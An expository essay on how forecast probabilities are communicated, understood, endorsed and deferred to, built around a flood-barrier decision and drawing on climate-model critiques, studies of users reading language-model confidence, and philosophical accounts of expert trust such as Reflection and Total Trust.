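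The philosopher Roman Frigg, the statistician Leonard Smith and the physicist David Stainforth raised a different objection in *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models* (2013). UKCP09 processed a climate model's output statistically to allow for its errors, partly by comparing it with other climate models. But all current models share some errors, which comparing them can't reveal, as with the surge and river models. Suppose the main model predicts a 50 cm rise in a river's peak level and the others predict between 40 and 60 cm. The modellers might reasonably allow for an error of about 10 cm. If every model omits a process that adds 30 cm, the true rise is around 80 cm, far outside that allowance. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth concluded that treating such output as a basis for decisions could seriously mislead people, and doubted that anyone could yet make trustworthy projections in such detail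 to the end of the century.

Their objection would apply even if the Met Office had defined its probabilities perfectly, because modeller and user can agree on what a number means and both be wrong to trust it. It seems right about detailed local probabilities for the 2080s, which nobody can check against events for decades. The projections could still be useful. If building the wall is worthwhile at any probability above 0.02 and UKCP09 gives 0.4, the figure would have to be twenty times too high before building became a mistake. A council whose threshold is 0.35 has much less room for error and shouldn't decide on the 0.4 alone.

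### How users read an AI system's confidence

People who use a language model often have only its prose to go on. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined how 301 people judged answers from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' own confidence, calculated from token probabilities that participants never saw, ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 75 to 78% of the time. The participants' estimates did so only 59 to 60% of the time, not far above chance. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

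In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and the participants' estimates rose and fell accordingly. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's hidden confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. So ordinary words can carry useful information if someone ties them to a good measure. But people also treated an explanation's length as a sign of reliability, which nobody had intended, and longer explanations made them more confident without making them any better at spotting errors.

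Probability words such as "likely" may not mean the same to a language model as to a person. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) converts people's expressions of uncertainty into numbers, from 0 for "impossible" through 0.50 for "tossup" to 0.99 for "definite", and finds that language models use them differently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models translated the words into numbers much as people do, except that a model's prior beliefs about the statement distorted the translation. "A flood is likely" might then mean one number for a town on an estuary and another for a town in a desert. People agree closely enough on five expressions, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", that doctors and intelligence analysts have built standard scales on them. An official using a language model would do better to ask for a number or give it one of these scales.

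A model's stated confidence can still be a different kind of number from the one the user expects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) looks at models' internal activity, in which researchers can often link a piece of information to a particular direction. One direction tracked quite accurately whether the models' answers were right. The direction for their stated confidence was almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that the best models' stated probabilities predict their choices, since those probabilities can fit a model's choices without reflecting everything the model encodes about its own accuracy. But a user who takes "90% sure" to be a direct reading of that internal information is mistaken.

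Some displays also make it easy to mistake which event the uncertainty refers to. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word. The word-level display used token probabilities, so a reader could easily think a word shaded red was medically doubtful when the model was only choosing between synonyms. People who saw it agreed with the model 73% of the time, against 67% for those who saw no uncertainty. Those who saw uncertainty for each step clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. The three displays measured uncertainty in different ways, so we can't tell how much of these differences came from the level of detail and how much from the kind of number.

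People can also misread uncertainty when it is shown on a chart. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a forecasting tool on 16 nurses and shift planners at a German hospital. A line showed the most likely demand for care, and a shaded band around it showed other values the system treated as possible, so a wider band meant a less certain forecast. Participants scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 when finding the days that needed more or fewer staff, but only between 0.28 and 0.50 when finding the days with the least or most certain forecasts. Many looked for the peak or trough of the band instead of its width, even though a note explained how to read it. An official who made this mistake would think the forecast was least certain on the night with the highest predicted water. With only 16 people, the exact scores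 don't mean much, but participants' comments while they worked confirm the misreading. One also asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?", which a definition of the band would not have answered.

People can sometimes learn how an AI's stated confidence relates to its accuracy without anyone explaining it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's guess about which colour of dot was most common on a screen, along with its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the guess was right and were immediately told the answer. For some the AI was overconfident, for some it was underconfident, and for others higher confidence meant it was *less* likely to be right. At the start, people generally assumed that an AI reporting 50% confidence would be right about 65% of the time. Over 50 rounds, correct judgements rose from 55% to 87% among those with the overconfident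 AI, and from 62% to 88% among those with the underconfident one. The reversed scale was much harder, and 44% of the people given it never really learned to use it.

So a user can learn to translate a number for herself even if she and the modeller don't share its meaning. But the participants got immediate feedback, and the AI was wrong half the time, so they had plenty of errors to learn from. In a town that floods on one high tide in ten, the official would need about a month to see fifty high tides, and around five of them would bring floods. Her translation might also fail when she most needed it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time, and that the gap grew as questions got harder. If she had learned to take a few points off on ordinary tides, she would take off too few on an unusual one.

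### Uncertainty that resists percentages

Sometimes no number or scale seems to fit. *Beyond Quantification* distinguishes gaps in knowledge, which more information could fill, from situations that people can legitimately interpret in several ways. A doctor can sensibly put the chance of a bacterial infection at 70%. Delacroix and colleagues contrast this with a case of possible domestic abuse, in which a patient keeps returning with vague complaints and the doctor has to decide what to ask and what to write down.

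Whether someone is abusing the patient is a question of fact, as is whether a written record would put her in danger if her partner saw it. A probability for either could meet all four conditions, however hard it might be to estimate. Whether the doctor *should* make the record is a different kind of question, because "70% appropriate" doesn't refer to an event that anyone could check later, so the modeller and the doctor have nothing to agree on. They could choose an event, such as a review panel approving the record, but then the number would only be the probability that the panel approves, and the panel could be wrong.

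Delacroix and colleagues therefore seem right about some of the doctor's uncertainty, but not all of it. Our official might face a similar mixture if a care home stood behind the quay. She could use probabilities for a flood and for the harm that an evacuation would do to frail residents. They wouldn't tell her whether to move a resident who refuses to go. (Some philosophers do assign probabilities to moral views. Delacroix and colleagues accept that this can help an individual decide, but worry that it cuts short the conversations in which a profession works out its values. They offer no experiment to show that it does.)

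Experts might also use the point as an excuse not to give numbers. A 2007 American intelligence estimate on Iraq declined to put precise numbers on its judgements because they would "imply more rigor than we intend". Issues in Science and Technology argues that decision-makers need numbers, or words with agreed numerical equivalents, and that experts who prefer vaguer words are putting their own preferences first. This seems right wherever there is an event to forecast. An official with a threshold of 0.2 has to put some number on "we cannot rule out a flood", and the forecaster is better placed to choose it.

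Delacroix and colleagues want professions to decide together how AI systems express uncertainty. For suspected abuse, doctors, ethicists and patients' advocates might agree on when a system should raise a concern and how it should word it, and revise the rules as they learn. A system for teachers might distinguish comments on an essay that rest on a contested cultural reading from those that concern plain errors. People in the profession are well placed to make these distinctions. But agreeing on the words doesn't guarantee that people will understand them, as Kent found with his own board. The designers of the nurse-scheduling tool consulted an experienced shift planner, and its users still misread the bands.

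Whoever chooses the words should test them on people who didn't help choose them. Issues in Science and Technology recommends asking a few people from the intended audience to put the message in their own words. To do this, the forecasting centre would send the official a sample bulletin before the flood season and ask her which tides the 0.3 covers, what the centre assumed about the sluice, and whether anyone there believes the figure.

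## What it takes to endorse someone else's estimate

Suppose the forecasting centre answers those questions well. It tells the official that 0.3 is the duty forecaster's own credence that tonight's tide will flood the official's quay, and that it allows for the chance that the sluice fails. The official now understands the claim, but she still has to decide whether to endorse it, which means adopting it as her own when she decides about the barrier, with reasons she could defend.

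Four things can pass for endorsement, so it is easy to demand too much of the official. She might understand how the forecasting system works, including the equations that turn wind and air pressure into a height of water. She might understand what its estimate means. She might believe the estimate, so that her own credence in a flood is 0.3. Or she might accept it for tonight, which means using it as a premise when she decides about the barrier. A person can do one of these without doing the others. The official knows which quay the 0.3 refers to even though she couldn't write the code for the tidal equations, and a programmer who wrote that code may not know which quay it is.

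The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of treating it as a premise. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent for the length of a trial while privately doubting it. Michael Bratman added that what a person accepts can reasonably vary with the situation. Someone planning building work might assume it will cost the builder's highest estimate, because running out of money halfway would be awkward, yet refuse to bet that it will cost that much.

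The official may find it hard to justify accepting a figure she doesn't believe. If her own credence in a flood is only 0.15, raising the barrier still looks like a waste of money to her. But the 0.15 may not be a considered judgement. After a run of dry nights, a flood may just *feel* unlikely to her, even if she trusts the forecasters more than her feelings. She then has no good reason to prefer 0.15, and can accept 0.3 while the feeling lingers. If she knows that the council dredged the channel last week and that the forecasters haven't heard, she does have a reason to prefer her own figure. Accepting 0.3 would then need some other justification, such as a rule that binds every official to the centre's forecasts because the ones who overrule them are usually wrong.

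She can endorse the estimate without a matching gut feeling. She doesn't need to believe the exact figure either, since a considered judgement that the chance is above 0.2 is enough for tonight's decision. Whether she needs to understand how the system works depends on where else she could get reasons for endorsing the estimate.

### Judgements that somebody owns

J. Q. Smith's rule is that the probabilities in a justified decision must come from "you or an expert you trust". Under this rule, the official doesn't need to understand the system if she can rely on an expert's judgement in place of her own. But an expert must actually hold that judgement, and Bird and colleagues think complex AI systems make this very hard. On the traditional Bayesian account, a modeller who endorsed the result as their own would have to believe all of it, which Bird and colleagues call an "impossibly high bar".

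Rougier and Crucifix apply the rule to scientists, who they say should "own the judgement" they offer a decision-maker. A climate scientist who answers a question with "according to the recent IPCC report" (Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change) is passing on someone else's probability. He stakes nothing on it, so they think the decision-maker should treat it as worthless. They also hold that nobody owns the judgements in the panel's reports, so an official who adopted the reports as her expert could still be blamed. They compare her to the managers who once believed that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM equipment.

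"Worthless" seems too strong. Rougier and Crucifix themselves call the reports valuable sources of information, and advise decision-makers to consult a climate scientist who has read them and knows how the panel works. That scientist didn't do most of the research either, but having read it all, he is willing to state his own probability and explain why it differs from the printed one. So a person can make a judgement his own without having produced everything behind it. It isn't obvious why our official couldn't do the same with the centre's bulletins, though she would know much less about when to discount them.

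Some evidence suggests that the panel's experts also make judgements of their own. The philosopher Wendy Parker's *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* describes how they handled global warming projections in 2007. For each scenario of future emissions, the experts judged it "likely", meaning at least 66% probable, that warming would fall between 40% below and 60% above the average of the leading models. If the models averaged 3 degrees, the range would be 1.8 to 4.8 degrees. These ranges were often wider than those to which individual modelling studies had assigned a 90% probability. The experts had looked at the studies' probabilities and declined to adopt them, as the owner of a judgement should be able to do. But the panel didn't explain how they settled on their ranges, so a reader who wanted to examine the reasons had nobody in particular to ask.

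Modellers sometimes publish figures that they wouldn't adopt themselves. In Parker's example, the report behind the UK's 2009 climate projections advised users that they could generally rely on the probability distributions between the 10% and 90% levels but not beyond, and acknowledged that the method left out some significant sources of uncertainty. A council building a flood wall to withstand all but the worst 2% of outcomes would have been using the part of the distribution that the report warned against, and even one that stayed within the limits would have been using figures that the modellers knew to be incomplete. Parker suspects that modellers publish such figures partly because methods for producing exact probabilities are available and give results in a familiar form, while methods for rougher ones are new and may look less rigorous.

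The risk of mistakes is one reason why Rougier and Crucifix think that no single scientist can own a large climate simulator. Many people run the core of a simulator repeatedly, so we can hope that they have found its large errors. But a scientist may use the scripts for a particular experiment only once, and it's easy to load the wrong starting conditions or extract the wrong summary from gigabytes of output. Rougier and Crucifix recommend using smaller models as well, which one scientist can write, check and run for millions of simulated years, so that she can own both the model and the judgements that follow from it.

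The small model may leave out a lot of physics, which could make it less useful. The simplest flood model just repeats the town's base rate of 0.1 for every high tide. The official could own every part of that model, but relying on it would leave the town worse off than relying on a calibrated model, even one that nobody fully understands, so ownership can't be the only thing that makes an estimate worth endorsing.

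Parker (2010), in *Whose Probabilities?*, therefore asks for more. The paper defends a middle position on whether scientists should turn the results of several climate models into probabilities, and sets out three requirements: ownership, justification and robustness. In the flood case, the official might ask whether the forecaster holds the 0.3 as his own judgement, whether he has good reasons for it, and whether other reasonable ways of building the model would give a similar answer. Ownership alone does not give the official a reason to adopt an estimate, since a man could be certain that the quay will flood because he dreamt it.

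It can also be unclear who is supposed to own an estimate, because combining experts' opinions takes judgement. Aven and Guikema (2011), in *Whose uncertainty assessments (probability distributions) does a risk assessment report*, examine the common view that risk analysts should collect the experts' knowledge, combine it and report it without adding judgements of their own. Suppose three hydrologists put the chance of a flood at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The official raises the barrier if the analyst reports the mean, 0.3, but leaves it down if he reports the median, 0.1. None of the hydrologists believes 0.3, so if anyone owns that figure, it's the analyst who chose the mean.

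Simon French, the Bayesian statistician who wants users to hear about uncertainties left out of an analysis, argues in *Whose Judgement?* (2023) that the right person to ask may differ between a statistical study, a risk assessment and a decision. He adds that a model may combine the judgements of several people. In a later paper, he points out that even after they have all contributed, somebody has to judge whether the analysis is good enough to draw a conclusion from. The hydrologists can't settle that for the official by supplying their numbers, so she has to judge it herself or find an expert who will.

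### Relying on reasons that other people have

In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it. It is enough to have good reasons to think someone else has it. His best-known example is a particle physics experiment whose published report had 99 authors. None of them could have done all the work, and some wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at particular numbers. If knowledge required each person to hold all the evidence, nobody would know the result, which Hardwig thought absurd. He concluded that relying on others is often more rational than working things out for oneself.

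If Hardwig is right, endorsement can't require the official to understand how the forecasting system works. The forecasters don't meet that standard themselves. The forecaster who gave her the 0.3 relies on an oceanographer for the surge, and the oceanographer relies on engineers for the tide gauge readings. None of them could do another's job without further training. An official who insisted on checking everything herself would end up with a cruder estimate than theirs.

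This doesn't entitle the official to endorse whatever the centre publishes. She can rely on other people's reasons for an estimate, but somebody has to have those reasons. Suppose ten teams each check one component of a flood model and find that any remaining error in it would change the final probability by at most 0.02. Every team can truthfully report that its component is sound enough. But if the errors all push in the same direction and add up, the centre's estimate of 0.3 could shift to anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and the official's threshold for acting lies inside that range. She could have excellent reasons to trust each team and still lack a reason to trust the 0.3, because nobody has checked how the errors combine.

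The philosopher Eric Winsberg thinks climate models are in roughly this position. As Parker reports his argument, scientists inherit modelling choices that other people made, sometimes decades earlier, and the effect of each choice depends on the others in ways that nobody can separate. Hardwig's physicists also divided their labour, but they did so to answer one question in one experiment. Someone might still have good reasons to trust a whole model without having reasons to trust each part, for instance because its past forecasts have been accurate. That is a different kind of reason from those the ten teams have, and trust among the teams would not provide it.

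Winsberg also seems to doubt that the idea of ownership makes sense for groups, and Parker allows that they may need a somewhat different notion. One practical possibility is to bring experts together for several days with a skilled facilitator, as Rougier and Crucifix recommend. The experts question one another until they have exposed as many hidden conditions as they can, such as an unstated assumption that the simulator is correct. Rougier and Crucifix imagine a scientist who leaves such a meeting with a range of 0.5 to 2.75 metres for the rise in the highest water level in the Thames Estuary by 2100. Her range is wider than the one she brought because her colleagues pointed out uncertainties she had overlooked. She hasn't done their research, but she has heard their objections and can defend the range as her own.

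She might lose the job by being honest. Rougier and Crucifix warn that decision-makers may reject experts who give wide ranges and choose rivals who present a narrow range as a mark of expertise. A range can also be too wide to help anyone choose between the options. The official wants to endorse something more definite than "it might flood" without having to endorse exactly 0.3.

### Endorsing part of an estimate

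The IPCC's way of presenting uncertainty could help her. It often gives a range of probabilities and states how confident its experts are in that range, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The experts base this rating on how much good evidence there is and how far it agrees. For example, in its fifth assessment, the panel expressed medium confidence that 1983 to 2012 was likely the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere. "Likely" means a probability of 66% to 100%, and "medium confidence" describes how well supported that probability is.

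Bradley, Helgeson and Hill ask in *Climate Change Assessments* how anyone could make decisions with such statements. The usual method, maximising expected value, requires a single probability and doesn't take confidence into account. They illustrate the problem with two coins. You know nothing about one, and have seen the other land heads on about half of 1,000 tosses. If pressed for a probability of heads, you might say one half for each. Many people would still prefer to bet on the coin they have watched, but someone who uses only the single probabilities can't have that preference.

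Suppose the forecasting centre adopts the panel's format. It tells the official that the chance of a flood tonight is between 0.25 and 0.35 (medium confidence) and between 0.1 and 0.6 (high confidence). The two statements are compatible because people can be more confident of a less precise claim.

| Range | Confidence | Expected loss with the barrier down | Cost of raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
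| 0.25 to 0.35 | Medium | 25 to 35 | 20 |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | High | 10 to 60 | 20 |

If she uses the narrower range, she should raise the barrier, because every probability in it is above 0.2. The wider range doesn't settle whether to raise it, because she should leave it down at 0.1 and raise it at 0.6.

Bradley and two colleagues use a decision model developed by one of them, Brian Hill, in which the stakes determine which range to use. The official starts with her best estimates and surrounds them with wider and wider ranges, holding each with more confidence than the last. She then decides how much confidence the decision requires, given what is at stake and how cautious she is, and uses the narrowest range that provides it. If medium confidence is enough for a decision about the barrier, she can act on 0.25 to 0.35 without deciding what she thinks of 0.3 itself.

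If the stakes call for high confidence, she needs a further rule for choosing when the probabilities in her range favor different choices. A very cautious rule is to choose the option with the smaller worst-case expected loss. That loss is 60 with the barrier down and 20 with it up, so she would raise the barrier. A less cautious rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected losses. If she gives the worst case a weight of one half, the average for leaving the barrier down is 35, and she would still raise it. She would leave it down only if she gave the worst case a weight of less than one fifth.

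For our official, then, the two ranges will usually lead to the same decision, but they can lead to different ones when protection is more expensive. For example, a stallholder on the quay might be able to pay £40 to move stock that would otherwise lose £100 of value in a flood. Using the narrower range and the cautious rule, his worst expected loss is £35, so he leaves the stock where it is. A hospital might be able to pay £400,000 to prevent £1 million of damage. These are the stallholder's figures multiplied by 10,000, so standard decision theory recommends the same choice to both, as long as each cares only about average losses. In Hill's model, however, the hospital can insist on high confidence and therefore use the wider range. Its worst expected loss is then £600,000, so it pays for protection.

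If 0.3 is well calibrated after all, that caution means the hospital spends £400,000 on each such night to avert an expected loss of £300,000. Bradley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Broome, who thinks that people without firm probabilities should do their best to estimate them and stick with expected value. His advice seems best for someone who faces many similar decisions and can absorb the losses. But an official told only "between 0.1 and 0.6" would have to invent the figure she put into the calculation, and I doubt she could defend it to the town.

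The panel's scale only ranks levels of confidence. It doesn't show how much more confidence "high" expresses than "medium", so she can't derive numerical weights from it to average the ranges. Averaging would also bring her back to a single probability, and she could no longer treat a well-supported 0.3 differently from a poorly supported one.

The approach depends on people using the confidence levels consistently. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that one group's "high confidence" may not match another's, and that nobody has yet built a scale to fix this. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* criticises a related proposal by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, and argues that the panel couldn't apply it coherently and that trying to do so might mislead readers. In their reply, *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025), the three philosophers describe the proposal as an incremental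 step, meant to make the panel's findings more consistent and its confidence judgements more useful for decisions. The official has an easier task than the panel, because she deals with one centre and can learn how its forecasters use the words. She can also ask for both ranges. Bradley and colleagues found no case in which the panel had answered the same question at two levels of confidence, and they recommend that it start doing so.

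### Whether the modeller's values come with the number

Their recommendation is partly about values. If the centre published only the range from 0.25 to 0.35, it would in effect be choosing medium confidence for everyone who read the bulletin, including the hospital. Scientists may pick a confidence level because it lets them be most informative, but how much confidence a decision needs depends on what the decision-maker has at stake. So an official who endorses a published range might also be adopting someone else's attitude to risk.

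Parker traces the philosophical dispute about this to Richard Rudner, who pointed out in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. Scientists therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want stronger evidence that a medical procedure is safe for children than that a batch of shampoo bottles meets its specifications. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can assign probabilities and let decision-makers use their own values to judge whether those probabilities are high enough to act on. The flood example follows Jeffrey's division of labour, since the forecaster supplies the probability of 0.3 and the official sets the threshold of 0.2. If that division holds, she can endorse the forecaster's probability without endorsing any of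 his values.

The philosopher Heather Douglas has developed a reply on Rudner's side. An estimate of uncertainty is itself uncertain, and a scientist who offers one implicitly judges that any remaining error is unimportant. Suppose the forecaster expects that another hour of work might change tonight's figure by 0.05, and he decides not to do it. That is fine for an official whose threshold is 0.2, but it could matter a great deal to a shopkeeper whose threshold is 0.28. The forecaster's decision to stop reflects a view about whose mistakes are important enough to spend an hour trying to prevent.

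According to Parker, Winsberg thinks this answer wouldn't trouble Jeffrey, who held that people simply have precise degrees of belief, which their bets can reveal. It helps here to distinguish believing from accepting. The forecaster may have a credence of 0.3 without having chosen it, but he does choose to publish the figure as good enough for the town to use, and he can reasonably consider the consequences of doing so.

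Winsberg's own argument is meant to work even if Jeffrey is right about belief. Climate scientists derive probabilities from model results, which depend on the modellers' choices. Often the evidence doesn't determine the best choice, and Winsberg thinks the choice then depends on social values. A team might represent storm surges in detail and rivers crudely because it cares most about coastal cities. Its model would give less reliable probabilities for a town like our official's, where the river matters too.

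Jeffrey's defenders could reply that scientists should correct for such choices, just as a doctor who knows that a test produces many false positives allows for them. But the doctor has only one test to consider, while a scientist correcting a climate model would have to judge how every past choice affects the probability in question, which Winsberg thinks nobody can do.

Parker has two objections, though she thinks neither refutes him completely. One is that convenience, rather than values, can decide what modellers do. They may add a process next because they already have the code for it, because they are experts on it, or because a leading group has added it and everyone now expects it. This seems very plausible, but it would do little to reassure the official. A probability that is too low because the river code was hard to write harms her as much as one that is too low because the modellers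 cared more about cities. To endorse the figure, she needs to know whether other reasonable choices would have moved it below 0.2, whatever the modellers' motives.

The other objection is that current knowledge doesn't justify exact probabilities for the future climate, and that rougher ones are less sensitive to modelling choices. If a different choice had raised the share of simulator runs that flood the quay from 30% to 32%, the panel's term would still be "unlikely", which covers anything from 0 to 33%. But the official's threshold lies inside that range, so she can't decide what to do with the barrier from a forecast of "unlikely" alone.

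The philosopher Katie Steele argued in 2012 that rough categories give value judgments another way to influence an estimate. Scientists who advise governments have to translate what they believe into a standard scale, and the translation is seldom exact. A forecaster whose credence is somewhere between 0.30 and 0.36 must choose between "unlikely" and "about as likely as not", which starts at 33%. The first could leave the town unprepared and the second could cause needless alarm, so he can hardly choose without some view about which would be worse. Steele and Parker can both be right, because most small changes to a model won't move an estimate into another category, but when one does, the reader sees a large difference.

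Gregor Betz, a philosopher who defends the ideal of value-free science, recommends hedging instead. Scientists can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, for example by giving a wide range or by stating only that something is possible. No sensible disagreement about values would then affect whether to assert it, just as we don't weigh the social consequences of error before stating that the Thames flows through London. A critic could answer that someone still has to decide how much doubt is reasonable, but values have less influence as the claim gets weaker.

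However, a claim may become too weak to use before it becomes uncontroversial. The centre might be able to state, in a form Betz would approve of, that the chance of a flood is between 0.1 and 0.6, but that range would not settle the official's decision. She would still have to decide how much weight to give the worst case, or whether medium confidence in the narrower range is enough. Those are value judgements, but they are hers to make on the town's behalf, and the forecaster hasn't made them for her by choosing which figure to print.

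## Letting another's probabilities guide a decision

People often act on an expert's number without weighing the reasons for it. Someone who packs an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain has deferred to the forecaster, letting the forecaster's probabilities guide her instead of her own. Philosophers have tried to say what deference involves and which experts deserve it. They count anything whose probabilities are worth deferring to as an expert, so a forecasting model can be one too.

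### Copying the expert's opinions

The traditional account is a principle called Reflection, under which someone who learns an expert's probabilities should adopt them. If the official hears that the forecaster's probability of a flood is 0.3, hers should become 0.3 too.

Reflection fails when experts are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose the official wants to defer to whichever of two forecasters, Ada and Ben, has the better judgement, but doesn't know which of them it is. Ada gives a probability of 0.7 that she is the better judge. Her probability of a flood tonight is 0.15 if she is the better judge and 0.65 if Ben is, which makes 0.3 overall (0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.65). Now the official learns that the better judge's opinions are Ada's. Under Reflection, the official should adopt all of them, including the 0.7. But she has just learned that Ada is the better judge, so her probability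 for that has to be 1. Adopting Ada's 0.3 for a flood would also be a mistake, because it allows for the possibility that Ben is the better judge, which the official can now rule out.

Several philosophers have responded with New Reflection, under which the official adopts the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Ada would then be certain that she is the expert and would put the chance of a flood at 0.15. This removes the contradiction, and the official leaves the barrier down.

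Dorst and colleagues argue that New Reflection is too weak, because it also permits deference to an expert who is reliably wrong. Suppose the official thinks a flood is as likely as not, but knows that the expert, whoever it is, gives a probability of only 0.2 to whatever will happen. The expert's probability of a flood is then 0.2 if a flood is coming and 0.8 if not. If the official learns that the figure is 0.2, she can be certain of a flood. So could the expert, if she learned that she was the expert. The two would then agree, which is all that New Reflection requires.

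Yet nobody should let this expert make decisions. A stallholder who can pay 50 to protect stock worth 100 should do so if the chance of a flood is above 0.5. Using the expert's probabilities, he loses 100 on every flood night, because 0.2 is too low to make him act, and wastes 50 on every dry one. If floods come half the time, that averages 75 a night. Using the official's 0.5, he would lose an average of 50 whether he always protected the stock or never did. (The example is artificial, and Dorst and colleagues accept that some kinds of expert could never behave like this. They use it to show that New Reflection can't be a complete theory of deference.)

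### Handing over the decision

Their own view is that deferring to an expert means preferring to have every decision you might face made with her opinions instead of yours. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The expert supplies only the probabilities, so the official keeps her threshold of 0.2 and the stallholder keeps his of 0.5. Both must choose whether to hand over the decision before they hear what the expert thinks.

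An expert who doubts herself can pass this test, though the expert who is reliably wrong fails it. Suppose she gives a flood a probability of 0.9 when one is coming and 0.2 when the night will be dry, and is unsure whether she is the expert. Reflection rules out deferring to her. But if the stallholder let her decide, he would pay 50 on flood nights and nothing on dry ones, an average of 25, so he would gladly do so.

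Nobody could check every possible decision one by one. Dorst and colleagues therefore looked for a condition on the user's opinions that amounts to the same thing, and called it Total Trust. Let *X* be any quantity, such as tonight's peak water level, and let *F* be the expert's estimate of it, whatever that turns out to be. The user totally trusts the expert if, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

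E(*X* | *F* ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

The left-hand side is the user's estimate of *X* on learning that the expert's estimate is at least *t*. If the official learns that the forecaster expects at least three metres of water, she should expect at least three metres too. The same applies to "at most". Her estimate has to be on the same side of any threshold as she learns the forecaster's is, but the two estimates don't have to be equal. Probabilities are a special case of estimates, because the probability of a flood is the estimate of a quantity that equals 1 if the town floods and 0 if it doesn't.

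The barrier example shows why someone with Total Trust would hand over the decision. If the official does so, the barrier goes up when the forecaster's probability is at least 0.2. If she learned only that it was at least 0.2, her own probability would be at least 0.2 too, and she would be content to have the barrier up. If she learned only that it was below 0.2, hers would also be below 0.2, and she would want the barrier down. She agrees with the forecaster's choice in both cases, so she can't expect to do better by choosing in advance.

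Suppose Total Trust fails because the official's own probability would be only 0.1 on learning that the forecaster's was at least 0.3. Suppose also that protection costs 29 instead of 20, and that the forecaster never gives a figure between 0.29 and 0.3. If she let him decide, she would pay 29 every night his probability was at least 0.3, to avert what she considers an expected loss of 10, so she would rather never pay. Whenever Total Trust fails, there is a choice of this kind that she wouldn't hand over to him. Dorst and colleagues prove the equivalence for decisions with any finite number of options, which takes more work.

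The condition has to cover all quantities. In *Evidence*, Dorst had proposed a similar principle that covered only the probabilities of claims, which is too weak when there are more than two outcomes. In the counterexample, adapted here to floods, a user gives 0.17 to a shallow flood, 0.56 to a dry night and 0.27 to a deep flood. A contract pays her 29 if the flood is shallow, but costs her 3 if the night is dry and 13 if the flood is deep, so she expects to lose 0.26 on it. The expert might have any of three sets of opinions, and would sign the contract under all of them. The user satisfies Dorst's earlier principle, but she wouldn't let this expert decide for her. This doesn't matter for our official, who cares only about whether the quay floods, but it would for a council choosing between several heights of wall.

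Total Trust also limits what the official can believe before the forecast arrives. If she is already sure that tonight's figure will be at least 0.25, learning that fact gives her no new information, so her own credence must already be at least 0.25. If her credence is still 0.1, she isn't deferring to the forecaster.

### Expecting the expert to be more accurate

Dorst and colleagues also prove that Total Trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable here if people always expect their own estimate to score better on it than any other particular number, so they have no incentive to misreport their estimate.

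Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a more direct proof that shows the link with decisions. It uses a measure, from the philosopher Jason Konek, that adds up what a person would lose over all possible gambles by accepting bad ones and refusing good ones. Suppose the official's probability is 0.1 and the forecaster's is 0.3. The two figures lead to different choices only for people whose thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.3. Those people do better with the forecaster's figure if the town floods and with the official's if it stays dry. Expecting the forecaster to be more accurate therefore means expecting his figures to do better across all such choices, with some weight on each. If Total Trust fails for one gamble, it also fails for others very close to it. We can then pick a measure that puts most of its weight on those gambles, and by that measure the official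 expects to be more accurate than the forecaster.

One measure of accuracy isn't enough, because a forecaster with a better average score than yours may still be a bad guide for you if your threshold lies where his errors matter. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.9 probability of flooding on half of all nights and 0.4 on the rest. Floods follow on 80% of the 0.9 nights and none of the 0.4 nights. (Dorst and colleagues give an example with these probabilities.) The forecaster's average squared error is 0.165, compared with 0.24 for an official who always uses the base rate of 0.4. But for someone who pays 85 for a night's protection and would lose 100 in an unprotected flood, following the forecaster costs an average of 42.5 a night, while never protecting costs 40.

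### Deferring on a single question

The official might defer to the forecaster about floods but not about share prices. Philosophers call such limited deference local. *Local Trust*, an essay based on Dorst and colleagues' paper, gives the example of a weather forecaster called Alice. The example's figures, spread over 60 days, are as follows.

| Alice's probability of rain | Days | Days with rain |
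|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 75% | 20 | 14 |
| 25% | 24 | 6 |
| 0% | 12 | 0 |

It rains on 24 of the 60 days, so without hearing from Alice you should be 40% confident of rain. If you learn that she is 75% confident, you should be 70% confident, because it rains on only 14 of those 20 days. This violates Reflection, which requires you to match her probability. But if you learn only that she is at least 75% confident, you should be 75% confident, because it rains on 18 of those 24 days. You totally trust Alice about rain even though you don't simply adopt her probability.

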